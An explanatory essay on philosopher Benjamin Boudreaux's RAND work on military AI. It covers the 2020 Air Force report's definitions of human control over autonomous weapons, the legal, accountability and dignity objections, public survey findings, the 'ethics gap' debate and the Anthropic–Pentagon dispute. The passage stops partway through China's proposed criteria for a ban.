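# Benjamin Boudreaux on the Ethics and Risks of Military AI

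## Boudreaux's career and the 2020 RAND report

Benjamin Boudreaux is a philosopher and former US diplomat who studies the ethics and risks of artificial intelligence (AI) at RAND, a nonprofit research institute that does much of its work for the US government. His military work covers weapons that choose and attack their own targets, and whether a country that sets itself ethical limits falls behind rivals that do not. More recently he has studied what happens to human judgment when software shapes decisions that people still formally make. He has done most of this work with colleagues, and the fullest account of it is *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a report for the US Air Force by Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues.

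Boudreaux holds a doctorate in philosophy from Berkeley, a master's degree in foreign service from Georgetown and a bachelor's in economics and philosophy from New York University, according to the journalism institute Poynter's online profile, *Benjamin Boudreaux*. Before RAND, he was a diplomat in the State Department's cyber policy office, where he worked on security, stability and human rights in cyberspace. He has also taught ethics and government to people incarcerated at San Quentin, a California state prison. Poynter also lists him as a professor at RAND's graduate school, where he teaches a course on ethics in theory, policy and practice. He is now a policy researcher at RAND, according to its interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), which describes his focus as the transition to "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake society.

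Much of Boudreaux's other RAND work is on subjects other than weapons. *Data Privacy During Pandemics* (2020), by Boudreaux, DeNardo and four others, offers a scorecard for judging the privacy implications of mobile phone surveillance during COVID-19. *Securing U.S. Elections* (2022), on which he is the fifth of seven authors, examines cybersecurity risks to election infrastructure and is listed on RAND's page about his co-author Elizabeth Bodine-Baron. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, covers dangers up to and including human extinction; Boudreaux is the third of its nineteen authors. His main recent contribution to AI governance is *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), written with first author Alvin Moon, a RAND mathematician. It gives a mathematical account of how people could lose their collective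 say over decisions.

### How the report came about

The Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources commissioned the 2020 report through Project AIR FORCE, the RAND division that serves as the Air Force's federally funded research centre. The team worked from October 2017 to September 2018 and delivered the report in October 2018, but it was not approved for public release until March 2020. New organisations and policies had appeared in the meantime, and Morgan and colleagues warn in the preface that the report "does not capture the current state of the topic".

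The report is best read as a record of what well-informed people thought in 2018. The passages on technology are the most dated. They describe self-driving cars as still needing a person ready to take over, and the strategy game StarCraft as something developers hope a machine will one day play well. The definitions are less dated because they are based on who decides to fire and when, which does not depend on how good the software is.

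The authors set out to answer five questions for the Air Force:

1. Which significant military uses of AI exist now or will probably emerge within 10 to 15 years, and what benefits and what operational or strategic risks do they carry?
2. What legal, moral or ethical issues do these systems raise, and how sensitive are US citizens to them?
3. What are China and Russia building, and do their leaders show any interest in norms or agreements that would constrain it?
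4. Do ethical or cultural limits on military AI leave the United States, China or Russia with weaknesses that an opponent could exploit?
5. How can the Air Force get the most from military AI while reducing the risks?

The last question reflects the sponsor's position, since it presupposes that the Air Force will use AI and is only about how. The fourth is about the worry over an "ethics gap", the supposed disadvantage of a country that holds its military AI to stricter standards than its rivals do. Boudreaux later wrote a separate essay about it.

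To answer these questions, the team began with the literature on AI and a first assessment of the legal and ethical risks. They then interviewed 29 experts: military developers and operators, academics and business figures, former Defense Department officials, specialists on China and Russia, and retired generals. Twenty-four of the interviews followed a fixed protocol, with short scenarios to give the questions context. The other five were informal because the chance to hold them arose before the protocol was ready or after the formal round had ended. The interviewees included Paul Scharre, whose book *Army of None* deals with autonomous weapons, and Robert Latiff, who wrote *Future War*.

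The team counted how often people mentioned each benefit and each risk in the 24 structured interviews. The counts reflect what came to mind for a small group that RAND had selected. They indicate fairly well which concerns people were discussing, but they are poor evidence of how likely any of the dangers is.

The team also drew on the interviews to develop a public survey, with 26 questions on the ethics of particular military uses of AI and nine on the respondents themselves. About 2,500 people in the United States took it online through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. People on that site choose which tasks to take, so the respondents were not a random sample of the public, though the report compares their demographics with the nation's. The team wanted to know what policies Air Force leaders would need, and how they would have to explain them, to keep public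 support for military AI.

The team reviewed US, Chinese and Russian programmes for the country chapters, drawing on publications from China and Russia and on English-language assessments. They also checked classified sources to avoid errors about foreign developments, but included no classified information in the text. Outside peer reviewers and Air Force specialists read the draft.

In a footnote, Morgan and colleagues limit the study to near-term risks and set aside the existential threat that some writers expect from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Boudreaux has since discussed existential risk at a RAND panel, reported in RAND's newsletter *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), where he focused on gradual danger. He spoke of "incremental harms that worsen over time" and compared AI to climate change as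 a possible "slow-moving catastrophe".

### Who can be credited with what

Forrest Morgan is the first of the report's seven authors and Boudreaux is the second. The others are Andrew Lohn, Mark Ashby, Christian Curriden, Kelly Klima and Derek Grossman. The chapters have no bylines, so no part of the report can safely be attributed to Boudreaux alone, including the chapter on ethics, even though he is the philosopher on the team. Journalists have sometimes asked him about the subject. Undark, a science magazine, quoted him on the US military's interest in AI "across all warfighting functions" and identified him as a co-author.

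Boudreaux's own views are easier to identify in *Does the U.S. Face an AI Ethics Gap?*, a January 2019 essay he wrote alone. In it he sorts the dangers of military AI into ethical, operational and strategic risks, the same division that organises the joint report. The essay appeared fourteen months before the report became public, but three months after the team had delivered its text to the Air Force. The record therefore supports at most that the scheme came out of the joint project and that Boudreaux has endorsed it under his own name. The same goes for the essay's main contention, that the ethics gap is narrower than it looks once one separates out the risks that rival powers share.

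The interview data, the survey and the chapters on China and Russia belong to all seven authors. So do the definitions that follow.

### Weapons, law and the loop

Morgan and colleagues define AI as the ability of computers to perform tasks that "normally require human intelligence", a definition they borrow from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. They recognize that this is odd, because once computers do a task routinely, it no longer normally requires human intelligence and the software stops counting as AI. This has happened with chess programs and tax software. The experts they interviewed were strikingly reluctant to define AI at all.

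The authors therefore prefer to talk about degrees of autonomy. A person who delegates a task, to a machine or to another person, gives up some control over how it gets done. A machine is automated if a complete script of known rules governs the task, and fully autonomous if it may proceed without rules or boundaries. Nearly all real cases fall between the two.

A *lethal autonomous weapon system*, or LAWS, is a weapon that, once launched, can find, select and attack targets without a human controlling the engagement. The typical case is an aircraft or missile that loiters over an area, searching for targets. The term is ambiguous even within the report. By this definition a LAWS attacks with no human in control, yet the report recommends that any LAWS should normally run with an operator approving each use of lethal force. The two statements are consistent only if "LAWS" refers to what a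 weapon can do, and its users choose how much human control to keep.

The *law of armed conflict* (LOAC), also called international humanitarian law, is the international law that governs how wars are fought, and it applies in every setting. It requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. The 2020 RAND report assesses military AI against this law and just-war doctrine, the older philosophical tradition on when and how it is right to fight.

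People usually describe the setting by a human's position relative to a "loop". The loop comes from John Boyd, an Air Force colonel who in the 1980s described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. For a weapon, observing and orienting mean detecting and identifying a target, while deciding and acting mean engaging and perhaps destroying it. Boyd advised completing the cycle faster than the enemy. The ethical argument is mostly about the third step, when someone or something decides whether to use lethal force.

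Air defence is a good example because the technology is old. Morgan and colleagues recount how, in the decades after the 1970s, air-defence systems became able to recommend an engagement or, in an automatic fire mode, carry it out without human intervention. Few people worried about killer robots, since these systems could decide so little. An air-defence battery also stays in place and fires at what approaches it, while a typical LAWS searches for targets, but both raise the same question of who decides whether to fire.

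A missile battery guarding an air base might pick up an object on its radar. Its computer would compare the object's speed and radar return with those of known threats and label it a hostile missile.

With a human *in the loop*, the battery queues the target and launches no interceptor until an operator approves the shot. Engineers call this semiautonomous operation. If the operator is distracted, doubtful or asleep, the battery does not fire.

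With a human *on the loop*, the battery fires by itself while an operator watches the screen and can cancel the engagement or stop it once it has begun. This is supervised autonomy. It reverses the default, so the battery still fires if the operator is distracted.

With a human *out of the loop*, the battery finds, identifies and fires, and nobody is able to intervene. It is fully autonomous.

The middle position keeps a person in charge only if that person has time to intervene. Morgan and colleagues write that when the loop "cycles too quickly for a human to meaningfully intervene", a weapon designed for supervision may be fully autonomous in use. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the operator at the air base needs ten seconds to look at a new target, check it against what friendly aircraft are doing and decide whether the computer is right, but the battery fires four seconds after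 the target appears on the screen. Even if the operator is alert and the abort button works, the first shot leaves six seconds before the operator could have a reason to stop it, so anyone who pressed the button in time would be guessing.

An operator has a real veto over a given shot only if they can understand the situation and react before the weapon fires. The same battery, with the same crew and setting, can therefore be supervised on one day and autonomous on the next. If a slow drone will take a minute to arrive, the software can wait while the operator thinks, but waiting to fire at a fast missile may mean losing the base.

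The operator keeps some control in the fast case, and can shut the battery down after a mistaken first launch to prevent a second. That is useful, but it doesn't help the crew of a friendly aircraft that the computer misidentified as a missile. The last real human decision before the first launch was to switch the battery to that mode, and whoever made it had to judge in advance what might fly into range.

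When the team asked experts how AI would benefit armed forces, they most often named faster decisions. Morgan and colleagues are less enthusiastic. They note that moving people, equipment and munitions often takes far longer than deciding, so quicker decisions may gain little. In a crisis, an adversary with more time might back down. A military that buys weapons mainly for their speed may also end up with less safe and less reliable ones.

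The technical barriers between the positions are also low. Turning a supervised weapon into a fully autonomous one may take only a change of rules or procedure, and removing the need for an operator's approval may take "the push of a button or a software update". The authors add that these easy changes are not safe, because controls are hard to make reliable later if designers did not plan them from the start.

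The experts thought that countries might hold back from autonomous weapons as long as their adversaries did, and that this restraint would loosen once an adversary stopped. Such restraint requires each side to know what the other is doing. But an interceptor looks the same in flight whether or not a person approved it, because the difference lies in a setting inside the enemy's command system. Morgan and colleagues compare the problem with chemical weapons, whose use is still bitterly disputed even though they leave physical evidence. Using a particular level of autonomy might leave hardly any evidence.

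## Autonomous weapons and the case for human control

If changing one setting can take a weapon's operator out of the loop, it matters what could go wrong afterwards. Morgan and colleagues sort the risks of military AI into three kinds. Ethical risks concern whether a use of AI is right and lawful. Operational risks concern whether the system does what its users intend. Strategic risks concern AI's effect on the likelihood and course of war.

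| Kind | Item | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Law of armed conflict | The weapon attacks civilians, or harms too many of them for the military gain |
| Ethical | Accountability | Nobody is answerable for a wrongful attack |
| Ethical | Human dignity | A machine takes a life with no grasp of what that means |
| Ethical | Human rights and privacy | Governments use the same tools to watch citizens or spread fake video |
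| Operational | Trust and reliability | Operators trust the system too much, or too little to use it properly |
| Operational | Hacking, data poisoning, adversarial attacks | An enemy breaks in, corrupts the training data or fools the sensors |
| Operational | Accidents and emergent effects | Systems interact in ways that tests of a single system miss |
| Strategic | Thresholds | Leaders use force more readily because fewer of their own soldiers are at risk |
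| Strategic | Escalation | Machines exchange fire faster than governments can negotiate |
| Strategic | Proliferation | Cheap versions reach terrorists and other small groups |
| Strategic | Strategic stability | A state fears losing its nuclear launchers and strikes first |

Automated air defences have already shot down friendly aircraft. In 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew, and in another Patriot incident that year a US Navy pilot died because the system misidentified his aircraft as an Iraqi missile. Morgan and colleagues attribute the Patriot incidents to automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer without checking it. In a 1996 exercise, a ship's Phalanx gun locked onto the aircraft towing the target and destroyed it, though the crew ejected safely. Boudreaux himself called AI systems "brittle and unreliable" in Undark's *The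 Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* in late 2023, and said that their effects in complex settings are hard to predict.

The three kinds overlap, as the authors admit, and a single event can fall under all of them. Suppose a drone circling over a road has orders to attack ammunition lorries. Jamming cuts its link to the operator, and it then destroys four lorries that turn out to be carrying flour for a relief agency from a neutral country.

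The misidentification is an operational failure, and engineers would want to know whether the training images were poor or someone had tampered with them. The ethical questions are whether the attack broke the law and who is accountable for the drivers' deaths. The strategic risk is that the neutral government believes the strike was deliberate and retaliates.

If the lorries had been full of ammunition, there would have been no operational failure and most of the legal and strategic problems would not have arisen. The objection from dignity would remain, because a machine would still have selected the drivers and killed them. Better engineering would therefore help with only some of these risks.

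### The argument from law

Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch argue that existing law already rules out fully autonomous weapons. As Morgan and colleagues present it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Attackers must tell civilians from combatants and avoid excessive civilian harm.
2. Where fighters wear no uniform, distinguishing them means reading behaviour, for instance whether someone approaching a checkpoint is frightened or hostile.
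3. Judging what is excessive means weighing lives against a military aim, which takes more than arithmetic.
4. Software can do neither.
5. So nobody may lawfully use a weapon that chooses its own targets.

The best reply is that the conclusion is too broad. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt grants that some autonomous weapons would break the law, but denies that this makes the whole category illegal. A weapon that hunts submarines in the open ocean will meet almost no civilians, so it rarely needs the judgments in steps 2 and 3. Step 4 also depends on the state of technology in 2012, when Human Rights Watch made the claim. Better recognition software weakens the part about telling people apart. It does less to weaken the part about weighing lives against aims, because that isn't a recognition problem.

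Some defenders go further and argue that machines may be more precise than soldiers, and so spare civilians. Machines don't get tired or bored, and one unit performs much like the next. According to the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, autonomy could improve how forces apply the law, for example by making strikes more precise.

But "precise" can mean hitting what one aims at or aiming at the right thing, and only the first is clearly a strength of machines. The drone in the example hit the flour lorries precisely. Morgan and colleagues make the related point that a computer can store a value to 64 binary digits without anyone knowing that the value is correct. To show that machines would spare civilians, one would have to compare how often soldiers and machines pick the wrong target under the same conditions. The authors instead cite evidence from image recognition, including skin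 cancer diagnosis, where software had beaten people at some tasks and still failed in surprising ways.

People also make bad decisions about when to fire. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with missiles that a person had chosen to fire.

The legal dispute is mostly about when a person must judge whether an attack is lawful. The manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on people, not weapons. Some critics, including the researcher Heather Roff, infer that a person must therefore judge every attack. Others read it as allowing an officer to judge all the attacks in advance, when the weapon is launched. This reading is much harder to accept for a weapon that will spend a week over a city than for one that will spend an hour over empty sea. Morgan and colleagues decline to settle the matter, but they later allow full autonomy in some circumstances, so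 they cannot think the law forbids all fully autonomous weapons.

### The argument from accountability

The next objection concerns accountability, which deters wrongdoing, makes someone responsible for preventing it, and establishes who deserves blame and who owes amends. Someone must therefore be accountable for a wrongful killing in war.

The second premise is that the weapon itself cannot be held responsible, since a machine can't be punished or feel shame. The third is that the people around it have good excuses. The operator and the commander did not pick the target, and the programmers and testers had no say in where the weapon was used. The law of armed conflict also has no equivalent of the negligence suits they might face in civilian life. If all this is right, a machine can kill the wrong people without anyone being responsible.

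Defenders reply that armed forces already know whom to hold responsible. The military lawyer Charles Dunlap points to the chain of command. Under the *Law of War Manual*, anyone using an autonomous weapon must refrain from attacks they expect to cause excessive harm to civilians, and may have to take more precautions the more autonomous the weapon is. Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force general, told Morgan and colleagues that commanders should be responsible, as they are for other conventional weapons. Critics answer that it is unclear who counts as "using" a weapon that several people approved, programmed and launched.

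The reply works well for errors that someone could have foreseen. If tests had shown that the drone mistook one civilian lorry in fifty for a military one, the officer who sent it over a busy road accepted that risk and should answer for it. But if the drone had passed every test and nobody can reconstruct why it failed, blaming the officer looks like scapegoating. Ordinary weapons also fail for reasons nobody could have known, so the objection is strong only if autonomy makes such failures much more common. Critics think it will, because learning systems are hard to predict and to explain afterwards.

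### The argument from dignity

The objection from dignity starts from the premise that every person has a worth that limits how others may kill them, even in a war where killing them is lawful. Its second premise is that only someone capable of moral judgment can kill in a way that respects that worth. On this view, machines lack that capacity, so it is always wrong to let one take a life, however accurate it is and whoever the target is. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, said that in death by algorithm "people are treated as interchangeable entities". The objection has had support inside the military too. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest US officer, told the Senate in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life.

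A related dispute is about soldiers' emotions. Human Rights Watch regards compassion as one of the best protections civilians have. Its opponents point out that soldiers also feel fear and anger, which get civilians killed. Both points are true, but neither is enough to decide whether a machine without emotions should be allowed to kill.

A stronger reply is that much accepted warfare would fail the same test. Gunners who shell a map reference behind a hill give no thought to the particular people there. If that can be permissible, a lack of individual attention can't be what makes autonomous weapons wrong. Someone who holds the dignity view could answer that the gunners at least decided to kill whoever was there, and could have refused. But the officer who launches a LAWS also decides and can refuse, so the question is again how much killing one human decision can cover. Dignity could also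 count in favor of autonomous weapons if they turned out to kill fewer civilians, since the people they spared would have dignity too.

Morgan and colleagues call this a complex question that they cannot resolve. They reach no verdict on any of the three objections and turn instead to a practical remedy, keeping a person in the loop. That person can check the attack against the law, answer for it, and bring moral judgment and feeling to it. People and computers also tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. But they note that having someone "in the loop" could guarantee very little, since a person who approves the launch of a loitering weapon might count as in the loop for every strike it makes afterwards.

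### What the public would accept

The survey tested how widely people other than campaigners and lawyers share these objections. The summary lists about 2,500 respondents, but the appendix lists 2,047 responses. The team discarded the fastest tenth, the slowest tenth and others that looked careless, then analysed the remaining 1,586. Each respondent received 71 cents for about ten minutes' work and rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

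Fifty-seven percent of respondents agreed that autonomous weapons are ethically prohibited because no one can hold them accountable or punish them. Forty-six percent agreed with the dignity objection, and 24 percent were neutral. Fifty-three percent supported a ban negotiated with other countries, and 22 percent opposed it. Yet 63 percent also thought autonomous weapons would be more accurate and precise than people, and the same share wanted the United States to keep investing in military AI. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have believed, without contradiction, both that these weapons would be more accurate and that their lack of accountability rules them out.

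Answers on particular uses varied far more. Morgan and colleagues asked whether it would be ethically permissible for the US military to do the following:

| Use | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles find and destroy targets without human authorization | 17% | 70% |
| The same, close to civilians | 15% | 72% |
| Armed autonomous drones attack enemy combatants | 45% | 33% |
| Autonomous weapons, when the enemy is winning without them | 40% | 36% |
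| Autonomous weapons, when the enemy is winning with them | 67% | 13% |

When the statement allowed the missiles "only if" they had human authorization, the proportions roughly reversed, with a large majority in favour. The wording makes this result slightly ambiguous, since people who disagreed might oppose such missiles entirely or accept them without any authorization.

The authors conclude that Americans object less when US forces are losing, and less still when the enemy uses autonomous weapons. The evidence that losing reduces objections is weak. The authors compare the 40 percent who approved in a losing battle with the 17 percent who approved of unauthorized missiles, but those statements differ in several ways. Armed drones attacking enemy combatants got 45 percent approval with no mention of losing.

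The second part is much better supported. The last two statements in the table differ only in whether the enemy has autonomous weapons, and approval was 27 percentage points higher when it did. An earlier survey by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, which Morgan and colleagues cite, similarly found that people supported developing these weapons more when they feared that others were doing so.

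Horowitz also recruited through Mechanical Turk, so neither survey used a random sample. In the RAND sample, 53 percent had a four-year degree, compared with 30 percent of the country, and 6 percent were Hispanic, compared with 18 percent. Democrats made up 44 percent of the sample and 31 percent of the nation, which probably inflates support for a ban, since they favoured one more than Republicans did. Men were also overrepresented, which has the opposite effect because they favoured autonomy more than women did. The RAND report gives a margin of error of two points for some answers, but such a margin is meaningful only for a random sample.

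At least one finding also looks shaky. According to the main text, respondents with military experience felt more strongly that autonomous weapons should be banned. But in the appendix, the average answers of people with military experience, government experience or neither all lie between 3.45 and 3.55 out of five, and the differences are not statistically significant.

The survey is most useful for comparing responses across its own questions. It is eight years old, so it can't show what share of Americans would back a ban today, but it gives good reason to think that people's views depend heavily on what the enemy is doing.

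### Matching an enemy's autonomy

Morgan and colleagues recommend that the Air Force design any LAWS so that an operator can approve each use of lethal force, and that it operate them that way in most cases. They say every such weapon must have override controls that let commanders intervene promptly. Some should also be able to operate under supervision or with full autonomy "as the tactical situation requires". If an adversary begins to use fully autonomous weapons, US forces "should be able to match this escalation" within the limits of law and ethics.

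One scenario the team wrote for its expert interviews shows why matching an enemy's autonomous weapons is tempting. An enemy invades an allied country with armed autonomous ground vehicles. The American vehicles need human permission to fire, so they respond more slowly and take heavy damage, and US leaders consider changing the software. It would be hard to tell the crews to keep accepting those losses. But a real commander would have to guess whether the enemy's vehicles were autonomous, which the scenario takes as given.

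That guess would be unreliable because neither side can see the other's settings. Very fast return fire suggests full autonomy, but it could also come from a system whose targets an officer had approved in advance. Suppose the American commander guesses wrong and switches to full autonomy. The enemy, who had kept people in charge, now faces faster fire and concludes that the Americans have given up human approval. By following the matching rule, both sides end up without human approval, although neither meant to go first. The switch takes moments, so there is little time to discover the mistake.

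Morgan and colleagues see part of this danger. In their chapter on the survey, they read the jump to 67 percent as a warning that wars between forces with autonomous weapons will be prone to escalation. But in their closing recommendations, they cite the survey as evidence that the public "understands the need to match enemy escalation". Both readings are possible, but the warning should have made them more careful about the rule.

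A trigger that US forces can observe themselves would be safer. The Navy's Aegis air-defence system, in service since 1983, has a supervised mode for attacks too large for its operators to manage. The reason for using that mode is the number of incoming threats, which the crew can see on their screens. A rule of this sort would cover much of what worries defenders, but not an attacking drone that has lost its link to its operator.

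That drone is also a problem for the override requirement. A weapon with a working override is supervised rather than fully autonomous, and the jamming that creates much of the demand for full autonomy also stops an override from working. The controls that would still work are limits set before launch, so these matter more than the override for a jammed weapon. Morgan and colleagues propose limits on how long a weapon may operate, where it may go and what tasks it may perform, and suggest that a weapon that strays could abandon its mission and return to base.

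The rule is also hard to reconcile with the objections it is meant to take into account. An attack that is unlawful because the weapon can't tell civilians from soldiers doesn't become lawful when the enemy builds a similar weapon. And if killing by machine always violates human dignity, it does so even when the side using the machine is losing. Matching an enemy's weapons makes sense only if these objections can be weighed against the harm of defeat. Many people would accept that, but it needs an argument, and the recommendations rest on it without giving one.

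### US policy in 2026

Official policy is looser than the RAND rule. The main document, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023), requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans LAWS nor requires a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before fielding, with exemptions that include supervised systems for defending bases and ships against sudden attacks. US diplomats have rejected the rival phrase "meaningful human control" as subjective, but Morgan and colleagues observe that "appropriate" is also rather nebulous.

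Critics are still unhappy with the wording. Tan argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and wants the Pentagon to update its definitions without starting again (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026). Other critics want a treaty that would bind all states. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though its approval does not make them law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

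Meanwhile, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies in June to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver (2026) in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. In the autumn, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

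## The "ethics gap" and agreements with rival powers

One argument for loosening the limits on military AI is that America's rivals have none. Bonnie Kristian, a fellow at the think tank Defense Priorities, quotes a senior Air Force officer named Moore, who told an audience that "we have a moral compass. Not everybody does." In his 2019 essay, Boudreaux called the supposed result an "ethics gap". He compared it with the missile and bomber gaps that alarmed Washington during the Cold War and later proved illusory. Set out in full, the argument is:

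1. The United States accepts strict ethical limits on its military AI.
2. These limits cost it capability, because they rule out some systems and delay others.
3. China and Russia accept no comparable limits.
4. The limits bring the United States no benefit large enough to make up for the cost.
5. So the United States falls behind.

People who worry about the gap tend to leave out the benefits of ethical limits, but they can't show that limits weaken a country without counting those benefits. A country that gives up one weapon and gains an ally as a result may end up stronger.

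Boudreaux accepts much of this. American technology companies saw helping the military as a patriotic duty during the Cold War, but Google had just given up a Pentagon contract because its employees objected. China was building a social credit system that scores citizens on their behaviour, which many Americans would consider unethical. Morgan and colleagues add that American weapons must pass a legal review, an "asymmetric hurdle" because China had no significant programme of this kind. They also expected Chinese companies to resist the armed forces very little, although some Chinese executives and scholars had called for limits on autonomous weapons since 2017. This evidence doesn't measure how much capability the United States has lost.

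Boudreaux's main reply is that China and Russia have reasons for restraint too. They share two of the three kinds of risk in his scheme, the operational and the strategic, since an authoritarian government doesn't want to build weapons that it can't control or that might reach its enemies. Morgan and colleagues suggest that such governments may worry about this even more than others do, because they prize central control.

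That narrows the gap only where caution also makes a weapon work better. A Chinese general wants a drone that can tell an ammunition lorry from a flour lorry, if only to avoid wasting missiles. But if the United States, out of respect for the people it kills, requires a person to approve every attack, the rule slows its return fire, and a government that doesn't share that value has no reason to copy it. Privacy is similar, and Morgan and colleagues judge China and Russia clearly less sensitive to it. The gap remains where limits slow a weapon down, or deny it data, without making it more reliable.

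Boudreaux also argues that ethical conduct is a source of strength because it helps the armed forces keep public support, which matters more now that anyone can follow military operations through open sources. He thinks it also attracts allies, technology companies and skilled staff. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks makes a related case for NATO's ethical principles, which may spread to countries that depend on technology from NATO members. It also raises the obvious objection by questioning what the moral high ground is worth "if Russian tanks are at your doorstep." The disagreement is partly about timescales, since alliances and recruitment take years to build strength and a slow weapon can lose a battle in an hour. China and Russia are also the countries least likely to adopt NATO's principles through trade, because they build their own systems.

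Boudreaux's last reply, made in one sentence, is that the ethical concerns reflect humanitarian values that "matter deeply", whether or not they bring an advantage. Because he thinks the gap will not "debilitate" the United States, he never says how large a disadvantage the country should accept for the sake of those values, which is what someone who believed in the gap would most want to know.

The 2020 report is more ambivalent. Morgan and colleagues looked for ethical or cultural limits that an opponent could exploit and "did not uncover specific exploitable weaknesses". This supports Boudreaux only weakly, because they did not compare how forces with different rules would fight. They also call it "unacceptable" to "cede the field" by declining to compete. They urge the Air Force to keep developing military AI, partly because China and Russia do not seem to share American ethical concerns.

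These positions are compatible, since a country can compete hard and still keep its limits. But "cede the field" is about whether to build military AI, while the ethics gap is about the rules for building it. The authors concede something to the other side about those rules. They write that requiring human approval risks a competitive disadvantage against a fast enemy, and their rule on matching an enemy's autonomy would drop the requirement in that case.

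### From Project Maven to the Anthropic dispute

The contract Google gave up was for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to analyse drone footage. Someone who believes in the ethics gap can cite Google's withdrawal as a case of the military losing a supplier over ethical objections. Boudreaux sees it as a reason for the military to show that it takes ethics seriously, so that companies will want to work with it.

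Morgan and colleagues saw a "deficit of trust" in Google's withdrawal. They recommended that the Air Force listen to engineers and the public, be more open about how it tests weapons, and publicise the restraint already in its policies. In their survey, the public was less worried about software like Maven's than about some other uses of AI, such as faking videos of foreign leaders. Publicity may reassure people who have the facts wrong, but it would do little to reassure the Google employees, who understood that their research would improve targeting and objected to that.

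Maven continued without Google. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which discusses Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, credits Marine colonel Drew Cukor with pushing Maven through the military bureaucracy, particularly from 2017 to 2021. Google's refusal therefore did less damage than either side of the argument might suggest.

A later dispute is a harder test of Boudreaux's claim, because this time the company wanted to keep working with the government. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, supported all lawful national security uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons with no person in the decision chain, according to the blog Sutra Team. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

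The courts have disagreed about whether Anthropic can be designated a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

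The dispute fits Boudreaux's view in one way, since the Pentagon refused ethical limits and fell out with a willing supplier. Sutra Team quotes Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, who thought the two sides were not far apart and that "it really came down to a breakdown of trust".

Pentagon officials could answer that they were defending their right to decide how to use what they buy, and that a contractor should have no veto over lawful orders. Boudreaux argued that the military should act ethically and that companies would respond, but he didn't say who should set the limits when the two disagree. The dispute would be evidence against his argument if the Pentagon found equally good models from companies that asked for no conditions, and lost no recruits or allies as a result.

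### Whether shared risks would stop a race

China, Russia and the United States might each rush unreliable weapons into service even if all three fear them. Morgan and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom" in which states skip safety work to keep up with one another, and Boudreaux used the same phrase in his essay.

An example with invented numbers shows when this would happen. Two rival states are each about to field a new attack drone, and full testing would take a year. A state that fields its drone a year before its rival gains 3 points, and the rival loses 3. For each untested fleet, both states lose 2 points because the risk of an accidental war rises. A state that skips testing also loses points from accidents among its own forces. The table gives one state's total when that last loss is 0.5 points and when it is 2.

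| | Test fully | Skip testing, own accidents cost 0.5 | Skip testing, own accidents cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival tests fully | 0 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Rival skips testing | −5 | −4.5 | −6 |

A state whose own accidents would do it serious harm does better by testing, whatever its rival does, so it needs no agreement to make it careful. If its accidents would do it little harm, it does better by skipping the tests, again whatever its rival does. Two such states race ahead without testing, even though they share an interest in avoiding accidental war. Each ends up with a payoff of −4.5, although both would have preferred 0.

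Shared interests therefore help most with operational risks, because a state that fields a bad drone loses its own soldiers. They help less with strategic risks, such as sudden escalation or the spread of weapons to terrorists, because much of the harm from a state's carelessness falls on others. Leaders may also rush weapons into service when testing would have served them better, because they underestimate how often the weapons will fail. An agreement could help by correcting that mistake or by making each side's restraint conditional on the other's.

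### China's proposal for a ban

A treaty would be the strongest form of agreement, but Morgan and colleagues thought one unlikely in the near term. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At the time, campaigners counted 26 states in favour of a ban, most of them without advanced armed forces. The United States, Britain and Russia saw great value in military AI and held that existing law was enough. Governments also doubted that anyone could verify a ban, because a weapon's autonomy is often a software setting.

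China was the exception among the major powers. In 2018 its delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but proposed that a weapon should count as a lethal autonomous weapon system only if it had at least five features:

- It carries enough of a payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
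- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

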